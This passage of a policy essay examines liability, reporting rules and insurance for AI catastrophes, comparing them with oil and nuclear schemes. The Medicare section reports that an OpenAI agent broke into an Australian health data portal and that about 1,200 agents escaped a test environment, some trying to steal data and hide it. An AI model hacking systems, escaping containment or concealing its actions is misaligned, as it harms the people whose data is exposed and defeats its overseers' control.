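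Joint liability has the opposite fault, because it can make a rich company with a minor role pay most of the damages. A cloud provider that expected this would charge developers more or stop selling small developers' models. It might also take a closer interest in the models' safety, and that benefit could outweigh these drawbacks.

A workable rule would base each company's liability on what it does with the model. Victims could claim from the developer first, without proving fault. A company that runs or sells the model would have to pay only if the developer couldn't, or if the company's own carelessness contributed to the harm. A company that only rents out computers or holds shares would not have to pay unless it knowingly helped or took charge of safety decisions, and an honest veto would not count as taking charge. The AI LEAD Act already contains part of this rule, since it lets a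 deployer leave a lawsuit only if the developer is solvent.

### The Medicare portal

A small test of these rules came in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Public criticism fell on OpenAI, not on Microsoft or any other partner. Nobody is publicly known to have paid compensation.

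The delay of about three months shows how little the reporting rules cover. Australia's data-breach law puts the main duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. SB 53 requires large developers to report certain incidents to California within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury. A report to California would not have alerted the Australian government either. In October the Trump administration's new AI task force warned that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences for companies that don't.

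An Australian whose records an agent had exposed would also have trouble suing. Since 2025, Australians can sue over a serious invasion of privacy, but only if it was intentional or reckless. The victim would have to show that people at OpenAI had been reckless, since the law has no settled way to attribute an agent's choices to the company. A negligence claim would normally require a real loss, and the known effects were minor. The government could have claimed the cost of investigating and securing the portal, but that might not have been enough to justify a lawsuit against OpenAI.

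The new proposals would help victims to different degrees. Under the Hawley and Murphy bill, OpenAI's liability would depend on whether it had installed reasonable safeguards on an agent that it should have known could hack. Under the CLAIM draft, liability would not depend on safeguards, but victims would still need to have suffered harm worth suing over. The European directive might not have applied if OpenAI was only testing the agent or using it internally, because the directive covers products that a company supplies to the market or puts into service in the EU. This gap could matter in a larger accident. In another 2026 incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, and some tried to steal data and hide what they had done, according to 葉.

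Australia has so far responded with plans and has not sought damages. In November it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI and cyber risks. Under these, officials are to consider deadlines for reporting misbehaviour by AI agents, but EconoTimes notes that the recommendations neither require reporting nor set a date for a requirement to begin.

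## Whether the money would be there

A liability rule compensates victims only if the company that owes the money can pay it. American oil and nuclear companies must show in advance that they could pay for at least part of an accident, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires this of AI developers. Anthropic has enough cash to cover a $1 billion disaster and perhaps, for now, a $100 billion one. A $1 billion disaster might bankrupt a smaller developer, and a $1 trillion loss would be more than any developer or its insurers could realistically pay.

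### When the liable company can't pay

If a company owes more than it owns, its victims share what is left with its other creditors. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $150 billion of assets and owes $100 billion to victims and $200 billion to suppliers. If all the claims rank equally, everyone gets 50 cents on the dollar, so the victims lose $50 billion. Long computing contracts could therefore shrink what victims receive, although a supplier would normally have to subtract from its claim whatever it earned by renting the machines to someone else. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would be paid first from those assets.

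The limit on what a company can lose also weakens its reason to be careful, a problem economists call judgment-proofness. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could spend $250 million to remove a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The public would avoid $1 billion of expected losses, but the developer would avoid only $100 million, so it would save money by doing nothing. If the law required it to carry $20 billion of insurance on top of its own assets, and the insurer cut the premium to match the lower risk, the developer would save another $200 million, enough to make the spending worthwhile. But if the insurer charged the same premium either way, the developer would still do nothing.

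Investors risk only their stakes. Amazon recorded a gain of about $50.5 billion on its Anthropic shares in the second quarter of 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An investor that sold its shares before a catastrophe would normally keep its profit.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, doubts that a lack of money is the main distortion in the largest developers' decisions. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the weak incentive to pay for safety research that also helps competitors. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, yet he questions one of the standard arguments for it. He still thinks insurance could correct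 some of the other problems.

### What oil and nuclear companies must be able to pay

Under the Oil Pollution Act, the companies responsible for an offshore facility in American federal waters must prove that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the worst spill it could cause. They can use insurance, a bond, another company's guarantee or their own finances. If they become insolvent, victims can claim directly from the insurer or guarantor. The cap on their liability for damages other than cleanup costs rose to about $168 million in 2023. The $150 million maximum would have covered only about 0.2 percent of what BP paid for Macondo.

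In the North Sea, oil companies guarantee one another through the Offshore Pollution Liability Association (OPOL), which dates from the 1970s. Each member accepts liability without fault for up to $250 million per incident and must show that it could pay. OPOL raised the limit from $120 million after Macondo. If a member defaults, the other members pay the claims up to the limit, which gives competitors a reason to care whether a newcomer is solvent.

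A parent-company guarantee makes the parent responsible for the obligations of a small subsidiary that holds a licence but owns little else. Governments and partners often ask for one before they let the subsidiary take a share of a field. BP's parent company paid for Macondo under heavy political pressure, and a guarantee would have required it by contract to pay.

Oil companies also provide security for plugging old wells and removing platforms, because these costs come due when a field no longer earns anything. In Britain, partners commonly put money into a trust or supply bank letters of credit years ahead, since the government can pursue any of them for the whole cost. In the United States, Apache had to pay to clean up Gulf of Mexico wells it had sold to Fieldwood Energy, after Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2020. A 2024 federal rule would have required roughly $6.9 billion of extra security,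 mainly from financially weaker companies, but the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would loosen the rule. Companies can estimate the cost of removing a platform fairly well, so they can agree on security for that more easily than for a blowout or an AI catastrophe.

Nuclear plants have the largest of these schemes. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of each American nuclear site buy $500 million of private insurance, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*. If an accident costs more, all US reactor owners must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total available to just over $16 billion.

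In the second layer, plant owners promise to pay after an accident. They would contribute about $25 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Because the scheme also covers suppliers, the cost falls on plant owners. Once the money runs out, the companies' liability ends, and the act requires Congress only to consider further action.

The American nuclear industry has never needed the second layer of coverage. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But the Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, which is well over $100 billion and several times the total coverage available in the United States.

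### What insurers will cover in AI

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that a catastrophe might be too large to insure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes its warning that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack enough capacity. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, reports that Anthropic also said insurers may lack the expertise. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that Anthropic doubts whether its current policies are sufficient.

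Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document covers AI's risks to shareholders but not the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the filing also discloses indemnities with no upper limit. After a catastrophe, companies owed these indemnities might compete with the victims for the same money.

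Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so they may cover AI-related losses by default. Insurers have been preparing to change that since 2025. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that more than 60 insurers have asked American state regulators to approve AI exclusions. By April 2026 the regulators had granted more than 80 percent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose cover just because a claimant alleged that AI was used. Insurers won't necessarily use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use one.

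Insurers have good reasons to hesitate. They normally rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent. For example, a fire in one warehouse doesn't start fires in a thousand others, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once. Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer uses or how carefully it checks the results.

Insurance had gaps for catastrophes before insurers began excluding AI. Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The family of someone who died in a blackout might therefore find that no policy pays for the death, even if none has an AI exclusion.

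In July 2026 AIUC published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may lie in conventional policies not designed for them, Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a specialised market to develop, as it did for cyber insurance. They may be right about small claims, such as those over bad advice from chatbots, but a larger market for these would not necessarily provide billions of dollars for one catastrophe.

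AI developers appear to have little insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. A second source thought the figure was much lower, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. Anthropic has not published how much insurance it has. Its insurance did not pay all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would pay some of it from its own funds.

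Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves, which EconoFact describes as setting aside investors' money for claims. A company can also create its own insurer, called a captive. A captive may help the company manage its money or get access to the companies that insure other insurers, but unless outsiders take on some of the risk, it adds little to what the developer could already pay victims.

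New insurers have begun to sell AI policies, but their limits are low. AIUC, which launched in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025), now offers up to $50 million per customer, which would cover only 5 percent of a $1 billion loss. Armilla offers up to $25 million. AIUC requires its customers to meet a safety standard and undergo outside tests every quarter, which might make their AI agents more reliable.

### Three sizes of loss

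The table compares these sums with losses of three sizes. It assumes that all the money is available and that a court has decided who owes it.

| Source of money | Amount | $1 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest limit from AIUC | $50 million | 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| OPOL, per incident | $250 million | 25% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| OpenAI's reported insurance | At most $300 million | 30% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
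| Price-Anderson | About $16 billion | All | 16% | 1.6% |
| Most one company can insure commercially, by Trout's estimate | About $20 billion | All | 20% | 2% |
| Anthropic's cash after its share offering | About $250 billion | All | All, on paper | 25% |
| Capital of all American property and casualty insurers | About $1.1 trillion | All | All | Nearly everything they have |

Anthropic's cash is the figure most likely to mislead, because the company needs much of it for computing bills and a catastrophe would probably reduce its revenue and its ability to borrow at the same time. The insurers also need their $1.1 trillion to cover hurricanes, car crashes and house fires, and they could not lawfully spend it all on an AI catastrophe.

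Developers' finances also change quickly. In mid-2025 Trout thought a $20 billion liability might bankrupt Anthropic, whose annualized revenue he put at about $2 billion. Anthropic is now far richer, but other start-ups are not. A rule based on a developer's current wealth would require regular checks of its finances.

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Microsoft each held roughly $100 billion in cash and short-term investments in late 2025, and much more in other assets. Even if each kept that $100 billion and added all of it to Anthropic's $250 billion, the total would be about $550 billion, just over half of a $1 trillion loss.

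### Should cloud providers guarantee a developer's debts?

The first argument for a guarantee from cloud providers is that they are able to pay. Suppose three providers each guaranteed $20 billion of a developer's liabilities, and the developer had $10 billion of its own. After a $100 billion catastrophe, victims would receive $70 billion instead of $10 billion.

Cloud providers also profit from the risk, through their shares and by selling models, and they could watch for danger. AWS already reviews some Claude traffic on Bedrock, and it would have a stronger reason to do this well if it had guaranteed $20 billion.

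Large technology companies already use their finances to support AI projects. In August 2025 Google agreed to guarantee up to $3.2 billion of rent that the cloud company Fluidstack owed a data-centre owner, TeraWulf, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Broadcom accepts Anthropic's notes in place of rent. These deals protect landlords or help a developer obtain chips. No large cloud provider is publicly known to have given a similar guarantee to the people a model might harm.

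However, a parent oil company that guarantees its subsidiary's obligations also controls the subsidiary, whereas Amazon owns about 14.6 percent of Anthropic and has no general vote. If Amazon gave a similar guarantee, it would be liable for decisions it couldn't make. It would reasonably ask for test results and a right to delay releases, which could give it the kind of control that worries competition authorities.

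A guarantee could also keep new developers out. At 1 percent a year, $20 billion of cover would cost $200 million annually. Anthropic earned more than that every two days in the third quarter of 2026, but Trout put the annualized revenue of Cohere, a smaller developer, at only about $100 million in mid-2025. A cloud provider might offer a discount to a start-up that used its chips exclusively, or refuse a guarantee to one that competed with its own models. Lawmakers could limit the problem by requiring guarantees only for models above a danger threshold.

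The disaster that triggered a guarantee would also make the guarantor less able to pay victims. A disaster caused by Claude would reduce the value of Amazon's Anthropic shares and could leave some of the data centres it had built for AI unused. Amazon could probably still pay $20 billion, but a guarantee large enough to cover a meaningful share of the losses from a $1 trillion catastrophe might bankrupt the guarantor as well.

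A shared fund would probably work better than a guarantee from one company to another. Cloud providers could contribute in proportion to their revenue from selling frontier models, while those that only rent out machines could pay much less. The fund would charge every developer by the same rules, so Amazon could not use its contribution to gain control over Anthropic or shut out a competitor.

### Compulsory insurance and a shared pool

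Trout proposes requiring the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe to insure against rare disasters that ordinary policies exclude, but not against routine mistakes. He would not let them rely solely on a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. He prefers a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own.

An insurer that covered all the leading developers would have a reason to pay for research that makes every model safer. The Institute for Law & AI published a similar argument about fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets only part of the benefit, because the neighbours become safer too, but an insurer covering the whole street gets much more of it.

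Cyber insurers have competed on price and breadth of cover and done little to make customers improve their security, according to a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that CSIS discusses. A single mutual insurer would avoid the price competition, but the developers would own it and might vote for low premiums and lenient inspections. It would need outside directors and the power to refuse cover until a developer fixed a serious problem.

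AIUC's report outlines a larger scheme modelled on Price-Anderson. As CSIS describes it, private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, an industry pool would add tens of billions of dollars, and the government would backstop both. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has also called for compulsory insurance like the nuclear industry's.

The nuclear pool is easier to fund because it has many more members. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 24 times the maximum payment for one reactor. A disaster involving one model might also frighten customers away from all five developers just when their payments were due. To reduce that risk, the pool could collect some of the money in advance and hold it in safe government bonds.

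Sharing the cost of a catastrophe would still give developers a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American plant owners created an institute to inspect nuclear plants and promote higher standards, because an accident at one plant could hurt every owner. AI developers could create a similar institute, though they would have to keep its inspectors from passing on commercial secrets.

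If losses exceeded the pool by hundreds of billions of dollars, only a government could cover them. This backing can amount to a subsidy, since taxpayers carry the largest losses while developers keep the profits. Trout suggests that governments could charge developers a premium based on risk and spend it on safety. That would at least make more dangerous developers pay more, although officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened.

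CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but wait for better data on AI losses before starting it. Data on small incidents would help insurers set ordinary premiums but might be little help in estimating the risk of a disaster with no precedent. Congress passed Price-Anderson before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, without waiting for a record of accidents.

The law would also have to define a catastrophe before one happened. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers had a dispute over roughly $1.4 billion of losses, partly about whether the attack counted as war, and settled only in January 2024. An AI fund could face the same argument if a foreign state used an American model to attack a power grid. The fund should pay victims before questions about the attacker are resolved.

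### Losses no fund can repair

Money can rebuild a power station, replace lost wages and support a family after a death, but it can't bring back the person who died. When American regulators weigh the cost of a safety rule, they value each life it would save at roughly $13 million. At that value, about 77,000 deaths would amount to a $1 trillion loss, and an engineered pandemic could kill many more people.

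A very large fund might also fail to buy what survivors needed. If an attack destroyed most of a country's large electrical transformers, the fund could not replace them quickly, because new ones can take years to build. During a pandemic, a fund could pay hospitals, but training enough nurses would take too long. Governments would need spare equipment and emergency plans as well as money.

Insurance cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The same is largely true of a permanent loss of control over AI, because courts and insurers might no longer be able to enforce a payment. Trout argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce these risks, to the extent that they have the same causes. Better protection of model weights, for example, could prevent both a costly theft and a much worse attack. But an insurer would have little reason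 to pay for a precaution that helped only against extinction, because it would never have to pay a claim for it.
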